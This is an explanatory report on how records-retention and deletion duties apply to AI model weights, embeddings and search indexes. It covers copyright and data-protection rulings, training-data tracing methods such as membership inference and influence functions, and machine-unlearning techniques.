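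The judge relied partly on the fact that the training images, at about 220 terabytes, were some 64,000 times larger than the 3.44-gigabyte weights. As with text, this difference means the weights can't contain a complete copy of the training set, but it doesn't rule out a copy of a particular photograph. She accepted that image models can memorize, for example when the same watermark appears on many pictures. Her decisive finding was that Getty had offered no evidence that the model had memorized any of the works in the case.

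The memory chip comparison matters for disposal because it means an object's status can change. The chip stopped being an infringing copy when the data was gone. By the same logic, a model that had memorized the dismissal letter would stop being a copy of it if the company actually removed the text from the weights.

### How far the evidence explains the difference

Taylor Wessing considers the two courts' approaches comparable and attributes the different outcomes to proof, which is mostly right. The Munich court had evidence that simple prompts produced outputs matching the lyrics, while the London court had no comparable output. A claimant who could show that a model had stored a particular photograph could make an argument that Smith did not reject.

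The evidence only partly explains the two rulings. The Munich court was applying an author's exclusive right to reproduce a work, while the London court was applying a rule about importing infringing copies. The Munich judges also reasoned from the model's outputs without deciding how the mechanism worked, whereas Smith started with the mechanism and called the weights "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt". An English judge shown a nearly perfect output would still have to decide whether it proves that the weights store a copy or only that they can make a new one.

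IE-Forum's *An end to the input output dichotomy in AI copyright* illustrates the second view with a person who reads a copy in one country and recites it in another. The recitation may be a reproduction, but it is a separate act from the original copying. For a records officer, the analogy is limited because weights, unlike a person's memory, can be duplicated in minutes, and every duplicate can produce the same text.

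The Court of Appeal heard Getty's appeal in November 2026. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* predicted that the appeal would leave some issues open. Appeal judges normally work from the facts found at trial, so they can clarify what an infringing copy is without a memorized photograph in evidence.

### The functional test

More than a hundred lawsuits in the United States allege that generative AI infringes copyright, but Lemley and Cooper found that no US court had yet decided whether a model contains a copy of a work. US courts have generally rejected the broader claim that a model is a derivative work simply because a developer trained it on copyrighted material. In *Kadrey v Meta*, decided in June 2025, the judge treated memorization only as possible evidence of harm to the market for the authors' books. The authors' expert could not get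 any version of Meta's Llama to produce more than fifty words and punctuation marks from those books, even with prompts designed to extract the text. Memorization varies so much between books that this finding is consistent with the recovery of a whole Harry Potter book from a Llama model.

Lemley and Cooper predict that US courts will adopt a functional test, under which a model's weights count as a copy of a work, such as a book, only when getting the work out of the model is "straightforward". They think the statute and earlier cases are little help, since copyright law has never had to deal with stored information that might or might not produce a work. Lemley has represented defendants in several AI copyright lawsuits, including *Kadrey*, but the test does not always favour developers. If a model writes out a novel when given its opening words, its weights would clearly count as a copy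 of that novel.

The Munich theory is close to the functional test. According to MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI*, under this theory a model can be a reproduction if it can regenerate protected content on request. But a US court using the functional test might have decided the Suno case differently, because 176 attempts would be hard to call "straightforward".

Lemley and Cooper themselves call the result unsatisfying as policy and suggest changes to the law. One difficulty is that "straightforward" has no agreed measure. It could refer to the number of attempts, the cost, the skill required or how much of the original text someone has to supply first. A company that holds the weights can calculate the probability of a passage directly, while a customer can only type prompts. The same model might therefore contain a copy for the company but not for the customer.

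If weights count as a copy only when the source text is easy to extract, a filter can change their classification without changing the weights. When a provider blocks outputs that match a protected book, ordinary users can no longer extract it, but if someone then leaks the weights, the book becomes easy to extract again. The classification also depends on the state of research, because a new extraction method could make a five-year-old model count as a copy. This is a problem for a records officer who has to certify on a fixed date that she has destroyed every copy of a letter.

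### Like Company v Google

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) now has its first case on generative AI. The Hungarian publisher Like Company alleges that Google trained its Gemini models on the publisher's news articles and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers. Szpunar (2026) advised the court on 3 November in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, but the judges do not have to follow an advocate general's advice.

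Szpunar recommended that the court decline to answer the two questions about training. There was no evidence that Google had used these articles to train Gemini, and the publishers' special right covers only "online use" of a press publication, which in his view does not include training. For completeness, he added that the text and data mining exception generally permits training on protected works. KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) reports that the exception requires the developer to have lawful access to the works, and that rights holders can opt out in machine-readable form, for instance through the robots.txt file that lists what web crawlers should avoid.

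His remarks on the trained model belong to this hypothetical part of the opinion, where he warns that some of his views are provisional, so they are a poor basis for predicting how the CJEU would classify weights. The Munich judges had said the CJEU would clarify the law in this case, but it could decide the case without saying whether weights contain copies.

In his opinion, Advocate General Szpunar accepts that a system using retrieval-augmented generation may make technical copies of the articles it fetches. According to the CJEU's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), whether the publisher's reproduction right applies depends on two factors. One is whether the chatbot gained access unlawfully, for example by getting round a paywall. The other is whether its answer merely reports the facts or repeats the article's wording so recognisably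 that the user no longer needs the original.

The case concerns pages that a chatbot fetches from the web while answering a question. The company's search index is easier to classify because it stores chunks of the letter word for word for years. Even a judge who thinks that weights contain only patterns could hardly deny that a stored chunk is a copy of part of the letter, whether or not copyright law allows the company to keep it.

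But copyright is of little use to the dismissed employee, because the company probably owns the copyright in its letter, and copyright doesn't protect the fact that he missed eleven days of work. Data-protection law covers that fact however it is worded.

### The European test for an anonymous model

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to personal data but not to anonymous information. A company therefore needs a legal basis for keeping model weights that contain personal data, and it can keep them in that form only as long as its purpose requires. These duties do not apply to the model if its weights are anonymous.

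The EDPB's opinion of December 2024 does not classify all models the same way. Some can never be anonymous, because their makers design them to supply personal data from the training set. One example is a model fine-tuned on recordings of a person's voice to imitate it. If the company had fine-tuned its model to answer questions about named employees, the model would fall into this group and no further test would be needed.

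The drafting model has a different purpose, so it would have to pass a test with two parts. A data-protection authority must have enough evidence that, with reasonable means:

1. nobody can extract personal data related to the training data from the model; and
2. the model's answers to queries do not relate to the people whose data trained it.

In its summary, the EDPB requires the likelihood of personal data being extracted or disclosed to be "insignificant", taking into account all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Extraction includes probabilistic extraction. A disclosure counts even if nobody was trying to obtain the data, as when a manager asks for help with a routine warning and gets the night supervisor's name and absences.

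The EDPB notes that models usually contain no records that anyone can isolate, but it does not exempt them on that basis. Parameters represent probabilistic relationships between the data, so people may be able to infer information from them, and the authority has to check whether they can. Under the opinion, information can relate to a person even when it is encoded in a form that only software can read.

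Information does not have to be correct to be personal data. The EDPB notes that personal data extracted from a model may be inaccurate because the model inferred it statistically. Suppose the drafting model generates a false claim that the night supervisor was a thief. The claim is worthless as a record of his dismissal because it fails the ISO standard's test of reliability, but it is still a damaging statement about him.

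The company has to document its case. Evidence can include limits on the personal data it collected, steps to make people less identifiable, measures against extraction and tests of the model's resistance to known attacks. A failed extraction is weak evidence on its own, so a company that fine-tuned a model on unedited personnel files would find it hard to show that the remaining risk is insignificant. It would have a stronger case if it had first removed names and identifying details, or had trained with differential privacy that treated all of an employee's data as one unit.

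If a company breaks the GDPR when training a model but then makes the model anonymous, the EDPB considers that the breach should not affect the model's later operation, provided that operation involves no personal data. Much therefore depends on whether a model counts as anonymous, which authorities have to assess model by model.

### The Hamburg position

Five months before the EDPB's opinion, the data-protection commissioner of Hamburg published *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper that took the simpler position that large language models store no personal data. According to the paper, a model handles a name as fragments called tokens, and its weights hold mathematical relationships between them. No token identifies anyone, whereas an IP address or a vehicle identification number refers to a particular connection or car. On this view, an employee can demand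 access to a system's inputs and outputs, or their erasure, but has no such right over the model itself.

If Hamburg is right, storing the fine-tuned model's weights is not processing of personal data, so the company can delete the letter, keep the model and concentrate on preventing disclosures. The training itself still has to be lawful.

The Hamburg paper's argument from fragments is too broad, because a tokenised copy of the dismissal letter also consists of fragments and is still a copy. The paper's better argument is that weights do not ordinarily preserve the order of the fragments, but this fails for a memorized passage, because a model given the opening will produce the rest in the right order. The paper also argues that extracting training data can take disproportionate effort. That may be true of a letter that appeared once in a huge pretraining set and false of an employee's surname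 that appeared fifty times in fine-tuning. The EDPB's approach is more work for everyone but, unlike the Hamburg rule, it allows for this difference.

OpenAI and Suno made much the same "patterns only" argument in Munich and lost. The rulings show how differently two German institutions have described the same technology, but they do not settle the GDPR question, because a copyright court does not decide what counts as personal data.

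Legal scholars considered the issue well before language models became popular. The EDPB cites *Algorithms that remember* (2018), in which Veale, Binns and Edwards argued that some models could count as personal data. They were concerned with membership inference and model inversion, in which someone who already knows a few facts about a person uses them with the model to estimate others from the training data.

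They compared a model vulnerable to such attacks with pseudonymised data, which has no names but can be linked back to people by someone with additional information. The GDPR treats such data as personal, at least for an organisation that has the additional information. This theory covers more than the Munich one because it does not require the model to retain any wording. A colleague who knows the night supervisor's name, department and leaving date might use the model to work out why he left, without recovering a sentence of the letter. The theory is also hard to apply in practice because an attack may produce only an informed guess, so someone still has to compare the result with what the attacker could have guessed without the model.

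### California's statute

California's Assembly Bill 1008, in force since January 2025, addresses part of the question. It amended the California Consumer Privacy Act to clarify that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", such as compressed and encrypted files, metadata, and "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information".

A business in California therefore cannot argue that information falls outside the act merely because it is encoded in weights. The amendment concerns the formats in which information can exist. The information itself must still meet the act's definition of personal information, so a whole model does not become personal information about everyone in its training data. The amendment also sets no minimum probability of output. A system that produces an employee's staff number once in ten attempts is plainly "capable"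 of doing so, but a court would have to decide whether the word also covers a system that does it once in ten million attempts.

The legislature wrote "systems" rather than "models", which matters for an organisation with a search index. An unmodified model connected to the company's index can output the reasons for the dismissal, even though its weights contain nothing about the night supervisor. That system can no longer output them once the company deletes the index entries, but the fine-tuned model might still be able to.

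The act covers employees' personal information as well as customers', and a business subject to it may keep that information only as long as is reasonably necessary for the purpose the business disclosed. If the company were subject to the act and its model could still reveal the letter's contents, the company would need a reason to keep that information beyond the seven years.

### Vectors in someone else's hands

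None of these copyright cases concerned text embeddings. If an index stores text beside its vectors, it makes little difference whether the vectors are personal data, because the text is personal data anyway. The classification matters when a company keeps the text on its own servers and sends only the vectors, labelled with document codes, to an outside database provider.

The closest guidance comes from a CJEU judgment of September 2025, *EDPS v SRB*. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, collected comments from shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes, kept the key and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, objected that the SRB had not told the shareholders and creditors about Deloitte.

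The court held that a person's opinions inherently relate to that person. It also held that whether coded data is personal data for a recipient depends on whether that recipient can reasonably identify the people concerned. But the Single Resolution Board (SRB) had to judge its duty to inform people from its own position when it collected the comments, and it could identify the people who wrote them.

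The vectors of the dismissal letter are therefore personal data for the company as long as it can match their codes to the employee's file. Whether they are personal data for the provider depends on whether it can identify anyone from them. Inversion programs can recover many surnames from vectors, so the provider cannot safely assume that it is unable to do so.

The same reasoning could produce different answers for one set of weights. Suppose the drafting model can produce only the phrase "eleven days of absence from the night shift". The company's managers would know who it described, but an engineer at the firm that runs the servers would not.

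In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding this relative approach to the GDPR's definition of personal data. Under the proposal, information would not be personal for one organisation merely because another could identify the person. In February 2026 the EU's data-protection authorities urged legislators to reject the change. It would matter mainly to outside providers, because the company knows who its own employees were, so their data would be personal for it under either definition.

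### Face templates

Legislators and courts have more experience with another kind of embedding, the face template. Face-recognition software converts a picture of a face into a list of numbers and compares it with other templates to find pictures of the same person. Like a text vector, a template means nothing to a human reader, and its owner can store or delete the source separately.

The GDPR treats a biometric template more strictly than the photograph it was computed from. It defines biometric data as personal data resulting from "specific technical processing" of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics that allows or confirms unique identification. A staff photograph does not automatically meet that definition, but a template computed from it to recognise the employee does. The regulation prohibits processing the template for that purpose unless one of a short list of exceptions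 applies. Converting a source into numbers can therefore increase an organisation's legal duties.

Hamburg's own authority took the same approach in 2021, under an earlier commissioner, when it moved to make Clearview AI, an American face-recognition company, delete the hash value the company had computed from a complainant's face. This is consistent with the authority's later view of language models, since the hash value is a separate entry that refers to one person and weights have no such entry. But it counts against the idea that numbers in general are too abstract to be personal data. A text vector is also a separate entry, usually with an identifier attached, so in this respect it is more like the hash value than the weights.

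Illinois has a similar rule in its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which covers scans of "face geometry" and excludes photographs. Companies argued that the exclusion also covered anything they derived from a photograph. In *Rivera v Google* (2017), a federal court refused to dismiss a claim on that ground, because a template made from a photograph could still be a scan of face geometry.

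In *Zellmer v Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court later considered the "face signatures" that Facebook had computed for faces in uploaded photographs, including those of people without accounts. Facebook compared each signature with its users' stored templates and then discarded it. The evidence showed that nobody could use a signature to identify a non-user or reconstruct the face, so the court held that the act did not cover signatures, even though Facebook had computed them from people's faces.

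The comparison with text is imperfect because a biometric template exists to identify a person, whereas a text vector exists to find passages on similar subjects. The GDPR's special rules for biometric data therefore do not apply to the vectors of the dismissal letter. The precedent is still useful for its condition that the numbers must be traceable to someone. As long as an index entry carries a document identifier, the company can trace it to the employee in seconds. A vector left on a disk after an incomplete deletion may have lost its identifier, but it has a weaker case for exemption than Facebook's signatures, because it can remain there for years and someone may be able to recover part of the text.

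The Illinois act also sets a separate deadline for destroying derived data, which the general records schedules do not do for embeddings. A company that holds face templates must publish a retention schedule and destroy the templates once it has achieved its purpose in collecting them or within three years of the person's last interaction with it, whichever comes first. That deadline applies even if the company is allowed to keep the original photograph for longer.

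## Can a source record be traced into a given model or index?

A deadline for destroying derived data, such as the one in Illinois, only helps if an organisation knows what it derived from each source. The company can usually check the search index itself to find what was derived from the dismissal letter. To trace the letter into a model, the company needs its engineers' documentation of the training, because tests on the finished weights are too unreliable to use instead.

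### Two meanings of provenance

Archivists and engineers both call this kind of knowledge provenance, but they mean different things by it. InterPARES Trust's *provenance [English]*, from an archival research project, defines the archival sense as the relationships between records and the people or organisations that "created, accumulated and/or maintained and used them". The Society of American Archivists describes two rules that follow from this idea: archivists keep records of different origins apart, and they preserve the order in which the creator kept them. A dismissal letter is much easier to recognise as one step in a procedure when it is filed between a final warning and an appeal than when it is loose in a box.

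For an engineer, the provenance of a file is the set of inputs and processing steps that produced it. An adapter's provenance would include the supplier's model, the training files and the settings. Engineers usually break both archival rules when they prepare those files, because they mix letters from several departments and shuffle them.

To meet a deletion duty, a company needs the information an archivist would keep, such as that a letter belongs to the dismissal files and is due for destruction after seven years. It also needs the information an engineer would use to find everything made from the letter. Most companies with a retention schedule already have the first kind of information but lack the second.

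### What a lineage manifest has to record

Unlike an index entry, an adapter carries no document identifier, so the link between it and the letter has to be in a lineage manifest, a list of the documents in each dataset, together with logs of what the engineers did with that dataset. For the records officer to find the letter, the company needs roughly this:

| Document | What it records | What the records officer can find out |
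|---|---|---|
| Dataset manifest | Each item's document identifier, personnel file number, dataset version, hashes, redactions and number of copies | Whether the letter was in a dataset, and whether it still had the employee's name |
| Training-run log | Dataset version, starting weights, settings, number of passes and order of the items | Which runs used the letter, and when |
| Checkpoint history | The run, step and storage location of each snapshot | Which snapshots date from after the model processed the letter |
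| Model register | Adapters, compressed copies and later models trained from earlier ones, with their locations | Where else the letter may have had an effect |

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. The common SHA-256 method always produces 64 characters, and changing one comma in the file changes the hash completely. The scan of the letter, the text extracted from it and the cleaned text used in training have three different hashes. The manifest needs all three so that someone who has only the scan can match it to the training text.

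The order of the items matters because it determines which checkpoints a record could have affected. Suppose the fine-tuning set has ten million tokens and the software processes 20,000 at a time, so one pass takes 500 steps. The engineers save a checkpoint every 100 steps, and the log shows that the letter was processed in step 312. If the run made only one pass, only the checkpoints from steps 400 and 500 were trained on the letter. Without the log, the company would have to treat all five checkpoints as affected.

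The records officer can use the personnel file number to find the employee's other documents, such as his warnings, which a search for the letter's identifier would miss.

A manifest can also be incomplete, for instance if an engineer added a folder at the last minute. One way to check is to compare the manifest's token count with the training log. If the manifest lists 10 million tokens and the run made three passes, the log should show about 30 million. A log showing 33 million suggests that the model trained on data the manifest does not list.

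A company that never made a manifest can still build one by searching the fine-tuning dataset, if it still has the dataset. It should do this before deleting the dataset, because afterwards it can only test the model.

### Membership inference

Membership inference estimates whether a model trained on a particular document. It relies on the fact that training on a document usually lowers the model's loss on it. But a low loss could also mean that the document is easy to predict, as a standard dismissal letter is, so the stronger methods make a comparison. They train many reference models, some with the document and some without it, and check which group the target model's loss resembles. The score is a ratio:

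score = likelihood of this loss if the document was in training ÷ likelihood of this loss if it was not

A score of 1 is no evidence either way.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran the largest test of this method. They trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and one billion weights on web text, and used 128 reference models for each attack. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a random training document scores higher than a random document from outside the training set, so guessing gives 0.5. For models trained the usual way, with one pass over the data, the AUC ranged from about 0.55 to 0.70, depending on the model's size. Ten passes raised it from 0.57 to 0.80 for one model, so the method should work better on a model that a company has fine-tuned repeatedly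 on the same files.

Even among the 1,000 documents that the method rated most likely to be training data, only 713 were in the training set and 287 were not. The researchers had put half of the candidate documents in the training set, so a top score multiplied the odds of membership by about 2.5 (713 ÷ 287). If the records officer initially put the chance that a model had trained on the letter at 10 per cent, a top score would raise her estimate only to about 22 per cent.

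The results for single documents were also unstable. For many training documents, the method's chance of identifying them correctly was close to 50 per cent, and the answer could change with the random order in which the model had processed its data. Documents from late in training were easier to detect than early ones. An average success rate above chance is useful for comparing the privacy of two models, but it is weak evidence that a model was trained on a particular letter.

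Simpler methods, which don't use reference models, often barely beat guessing. Some earlier studies reported an AUC of about 0.8 for them, but Hayes and colleagues explain that those studies compared training documents with documents written after the model was trained. A test can separate the two groups by date and subject without detecting whether a document was in the training data.

A positive result is also weak evidence that anyone can extract the letter. Hayes and colleagues could not extract any of the 713 correctly identified documents with a realistic number of attempts. The easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of success.

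The company could run the stronger test on its own adapter, which takes much less compute to train than a whole model. But about half of the 128 reference adapters would have to be trained on the letter, and the company would then have to delete those 64 or so adapters. A line in a manifest could have answered the same question without the test.

### Training-data attribution

Training-data attribution works in the other direction, from something the model wrote to the documents that made it write that. The best-known methods use influence functions, which estimate how the model's loss on an output would change if one document had been missing from training. Retraining the model without the document would measure this directly, but nobody can afford to retrain a large model once for every document. Influence functions approximate the result from the finished weights:

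I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is the training document and z′ is the output. ∇L(z) is the list of slopes that training on the document uses to adjust the weights, and ∇L(z′) is the same list for the output. If the two point in similar directions, learning the document also made the output more likely. H, the Hessian, adjusts this comparison for how the loss curves around the current weights. It is too large to compute exactly for a language model, so the methods approximate it or, in the simplest case, leave it out. The formula also assumes that training ended at a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of language models.

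Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked three such methods by retraining. They took facts of the form "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" and trained one model on the full text and another on the text without the sentences supporting those facts. For each fact that only the first model learned, they took the ten sentences that each method ranked as most influential. At best, 35 per cent of those sentences mentioned both halves of the fact for a model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text, and 26 per cent for a model trained on Wikipedia.

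Many of the other sentences were related to the fact. With one method on the Wikipedia model, 66 per cent of the top sentences mentioned only one half of it, such as Paris without France. These sentences may have helped the model learn the fact, so the low figures are not purely a failure of the methods. But a records officer who asked which records led to an answer about the night supervisor might get a list of rotas and job advertisements for night supervisors that omits the dismissal letter.

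The models in that study were small and trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens of text, but results for larger ones are not much better. Sindlinger and colleagues cite tests on models with 7 and 35 billion weights, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases. In another study they cite, a keyword search was better than an influence method at finding documents that stated a fact. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that no attribution method was best on every task in the DATE-LM benchmark.

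A more basic limit of attribution for disposal is that it only ranks documents someone already has, so the company must still hold the training text. If the letter is in that text, a search will find it with more certainty than an influence score.

### Matching text

OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, takes the simpler approach of searching a model's training data for passages that appear word for word in the model's answer (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025). The largest model it covers was trained on 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool can search this data quickly because the developers sorted every position in it in advance by the text that starts there, like entries in a dictionary. For each token in the answer, the tool finds the longest match that starts at that token. It then keeps the matches with the rarest wording and retrieves up to ten documents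 for each. For answers averaging 458 tokens, this took about 4.5 seconds.

Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not prove that the document caused the answer, since the model may have learned the same words elsewhere. Small changes in wording also break the matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables. The tool did better than a rival method on 7-token passages, but on passages longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower for ranking the true source near the top. If the model described the night supervisor's absences in different words from the letter's, the tool would probably miss the letter.

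These problems matter less if the company searches the fine-tuning dataset for the letter instead of relying on the model's answers. The records officer has the exact text, so she can search for several of its sentences, which allows for scanning errors and finds copies filed under other identifiers. This is the most reliable technical substitute for a manifest, but it requires a complete, searchable copy of the training text. That copy includes the letter, so the company has to delete or update that copy too.

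### What developers have to disclose

A company that buys a model depends on what the supplier discloses. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires providers to name the large public datasets they used and list the 10 per cent of web domains that supplied the most text, but not to list individual works. Providers give the total amount of text as one of three ranges, the middle one running from one billion to ten trillion tokens.

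If someone had posted the dismissal letter on a web forum in the top 10 per cent, the summary would name the forum but not the page, and would not show whether the provider had filtered out the letter. For smaller sites, the European Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rights holders on request whether they used a particular domain. The AI Office, which supervises the rule, does not check whether a provider used a specific work.

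The template is even less help with private files. Its section on user data excludes customer data used to fine-tune a model for specific purposes, so if the supplier had fine-tuned the drafting model on the company's personnel files, that section of its public summary would not have to mention them. The template's required parts also exclude documents that a system retrieves while answering, unless the model learns from them.

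Providers were slow to publish summaries of their training content. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. The duty to publish them had applied to new models since August 2025, but enforcement began only in August 2026. OpenAI published its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* in September 2026. Its disclosures on the types and quantities of data also apply to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", so one description covers several sets of weights.

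California's AB 2013 imposes a similar duty on developers of generative AI systems open to the public in the state. The amended text, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*, lists twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points and the dates of collection. Developers must also state whether the datasets include personal information. A "yes" would be true of almost any large collection of web text, so the night supervisor could not learn from it whether his letter was included.

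The first disclosures were general. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* names broad sources, such as public data and information from users, and gives the size as "trillions of tokens". xAI, the developer of the Grok models, argues that even this disclosure law violates its right to free speech. A federal judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026, and an appeals court heard the case on 18 November. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the court had not published a decision by 28 November, and developers still have to comply. A win for California would not make individual documents traceable, because the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

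Asking a developer may not work either. NYU Engelberg Center's *Tech Policy Experts at NYU, UCLA, and USC Call On CPPA* describes how researchers asked companies including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft for the personal data held about them. None of the replies addressed their question about training data.

### Personal data in the manifest

A manifest precise enough to locate the letter can also preserve some of its contents. A file name with the employee's surname and the word "dismissal" reveals the central fact by itself. But the company cannot simply delete that line along with the letter, because it may need to show which documents were used to train the adapter for as long as the adapter exists.

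Once the letter is destroyed, the company can reduce the line to a random identifier, a hash, the dataset version, the run numbers and the date of destruction. Nobody can reverse SHA-256 to recover the letter from its hash, but someone with a copy of the same file can recompute the hash and check whether it is on the list.

A plain hash gives weak protection when an outsider can guess what was hashed and check each guess against it. Suppose the company uses a standard dismissal letter in which only the employee, the date and the number of days absent change. With 5,000 employees, 365 dates and 60 possible day counts, there are about 110 million possible letters. An ordinary computer could hash all of them within minutes or hours and find the match. A hashed six-digit staff number is even easier to guess, because there are only a million possibilities.

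A keyed hash prevents this by adding a secret key to the calculation, so an outsider without the key cannot test guesses. The company should store the key separately from the manifest. Because the company can still test guesses itself, the hash probably remains personal data for the company under the reasoning in the Single Resolution Board case, and the company needs a reason and a time limit for keeping it. When the last model trained on the letter is gone, the company can destroy the key and the remaining line.

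Neither kind of hash helps if the former employee scans his own copy of the letter and asks whether the company trained a model on it, because his scan will not match the company's. The records officer should therefore add the identifiers of any near-copies to the manifest before deleting the letter.

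## Can a record's influence be removed from a trained model?

If the manifest shows that the company trained its drafting adapter on the dismissal letter, the company can remove the letter's influence by deleting the adapter and training a new one without the letter. Faster methods adjust the existing weights instead, but researchers have repeatedly recovered information that these methods seemed to have removed.

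### Exact unlearning by retraining

Exact unlearning produces a model that could have arisen without the deleted data. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) defines it in terms of probabilities because training involves chance. The software shuffles the documents, so two runs on the same files can produce different weights. Under this definition, training on the letter and then unlearning it must give every possible model the same probability as training without the letter.

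Differential privacy does not meet this standard. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that the letter's influence is zero only if ε is zero, and a model trained that way learns nothing from any document.

Retraining does meet the standard, but the amount of computation depends on where it has to start. The company would start from the supplier's original weights and process its ten million tokens again. If the letter had been in the supplier's pretraining data, the supplier would have to start from random weights and, for a model like Llama 3, process 15 trillion tokens, or 1.5 million times as many. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the energy alone for training a large model can cost several million dollars.

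A checkpoint can reduce the retraining needed. In the earlier example of a 500-step run, the software processed the letter in step 312 and had saved a checkpoint at step 300. The engineers can load that checkpoint and repeat only the last 200 steps without the letter, which avoids repeating 60 per cent of the run. If the run had made three passes over the files, it would have had 1,500 steps, and the engineers would have to repeat 1,200 of them.

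The company needs its other training files for any of this. It may have destroyed some of them under the same schedule by the letter's destruction date, in which case the new adapter has to be trained without them. The company also has to delete the old adapter and the affected checkpoints, because they contain the letter's influence and could help someone work out what it removed. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) cites attacks that infer or reconstruct deleted items from the differences between the old model and the new one.

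### Splitting the training data into shards

Bourtoule and colleagues designed a method called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training) to make retraining cheaper. The engineers have to set it up before they train:

1. They divide the training data into S shards and put each document in only one.
2. They train a separate model on each shard, without sharing any corrections between models.
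3. They add each shard's data in slices and save a checkpoint before each new slice.
4. When someone uses the system, it combines the models' predictions, for example by majority vote.

To delete a document, the engineers retrain only the model for its shard, starting from the last checkpoint before its slice.

The cost of several deletions depends on how many shards they fall in. A given shard escapes one random deletion with probability 1 − 1/S and escapes k of them with probability (1 − 1/S)ᵏ. The average number of shards that need retraining is therefore

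S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)ᵏ)

The table applies this to 20 shards, where retraining everything costs as much as 20 shards.

| Deletions | Shard retrainings if handled one at a time | Shard retrainings if handled in one batch | Batch cost compared with full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 10 | about 8 | 40% |
| 50 | 50 | about 18 | 92% |
| 100 | 100 | nearly 20 | 99% |

Batching helps because several deletions often fall in the same shard, which then needs retraining only once. Fifty separate deletions take as much computation as two and a half full trainings, while one batch of fifty takes slightly less than one. At that batch size, however, sharding has almost no advantage over retraining a single ordinary model once. Bourtoule and colleagues found that the time savings disappeared above about three deletions per shard in a batch. Slicing helps less than sharding, with an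 average speed-up of at most 1.5 times for a single deletion, because the deleted document may be in an early slice.

In experiments with 20 shards and 50 slices, retraining was 4.63 times faster for 8 deletions from a set of shopping records and 2.45 times faster for 18 deletions from a set of pictures of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder task with a thousand picture categories, retraining for 39 deletions was only 1.36 times faster, and the share of pictures for which the correct category was among the model's five guesses fell by about 19 points.

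The ImageNet result shows why the method suits small models with simple tasks. Each model learns from only a fraction of the data, and a hard task needs more data than one shard can provide. A language model split into twenty would also have to run all twenty parts for every token it wrote. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that an organisation cannot add shards to a model it has already trained. Researchers are still looking for exact methods that work for language models with billions of weights, and *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) proposes one.

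Sharding is more promising for adapters. When Bourtoule and colleagues started with a model already trained on ImageNet and used ten shards to train it further on a smaller set of images, accuracy fell by only about four points, or by less than one point when the model was allowed five guesses. A company that fine-tunes a supplier's language model is in a similar position, because the model can already produce fluent language.

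A company with a retention schedule also has the advantage of knowing most of its deletion dates in advance. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest grouping the data that people are most likely to ask to have deleted, so that fewer shards need retraining. The company could train one adapter on all the files due for destruction in 2029, another on those due in 2030, and delete each adapter when its year ends, without retraining anything. An early erasure request would still mean retraining one adapter, a legal hold could complicate the plan, and each adapter would learn from fewer letters.

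### Approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning adjusts an existing model so that it behaves as if it had not been trained on the deleted data. Most methods for language models need the deleted text, called the forget set, and a sample of text whose effect the model should keep, called the retain set.

Gradient ascent runs training backwards, shifting each weight in the direction that raises the loss on the letter:

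w(new) = w(old) + η · ∂L/∂w

The loss, −ln p, has no upper limit, so the updates keep pushing even after the letter's wording has become very unlikely. They also damage whatever the letter has in common with other text. Most of its sentences appear in every other dismissal letter, so the model may lose the ability to write any of them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, cite a test in which gradient ascent alone destroyed almost all of a model's usefulness on the text it was supposed to keep. When the researchers also trained the model on the retain set, the loss was 18 per cent. This combination, called gradient difference, minimises

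−L(forget) + α · L(retain)

where α sets how much weight the retained text gets.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the letter as an example of an answer that users dislike. It compares the probability p that the adjusted model gives the letter's text with the probability p₀ that the original model gave it, and minimises

(2/β) · ln(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

The constant β controls how quickly the updates shrink as the text becomes less likely. If β is 1, this loss starts at 1.39, falls to 0.19 when the text has become ten times less likely, and then approaches zero. Because the updates shrink, NPO is gentler than gradient ascent. It still doesn't protect other text, so researchers usually add a retain term to it as well.

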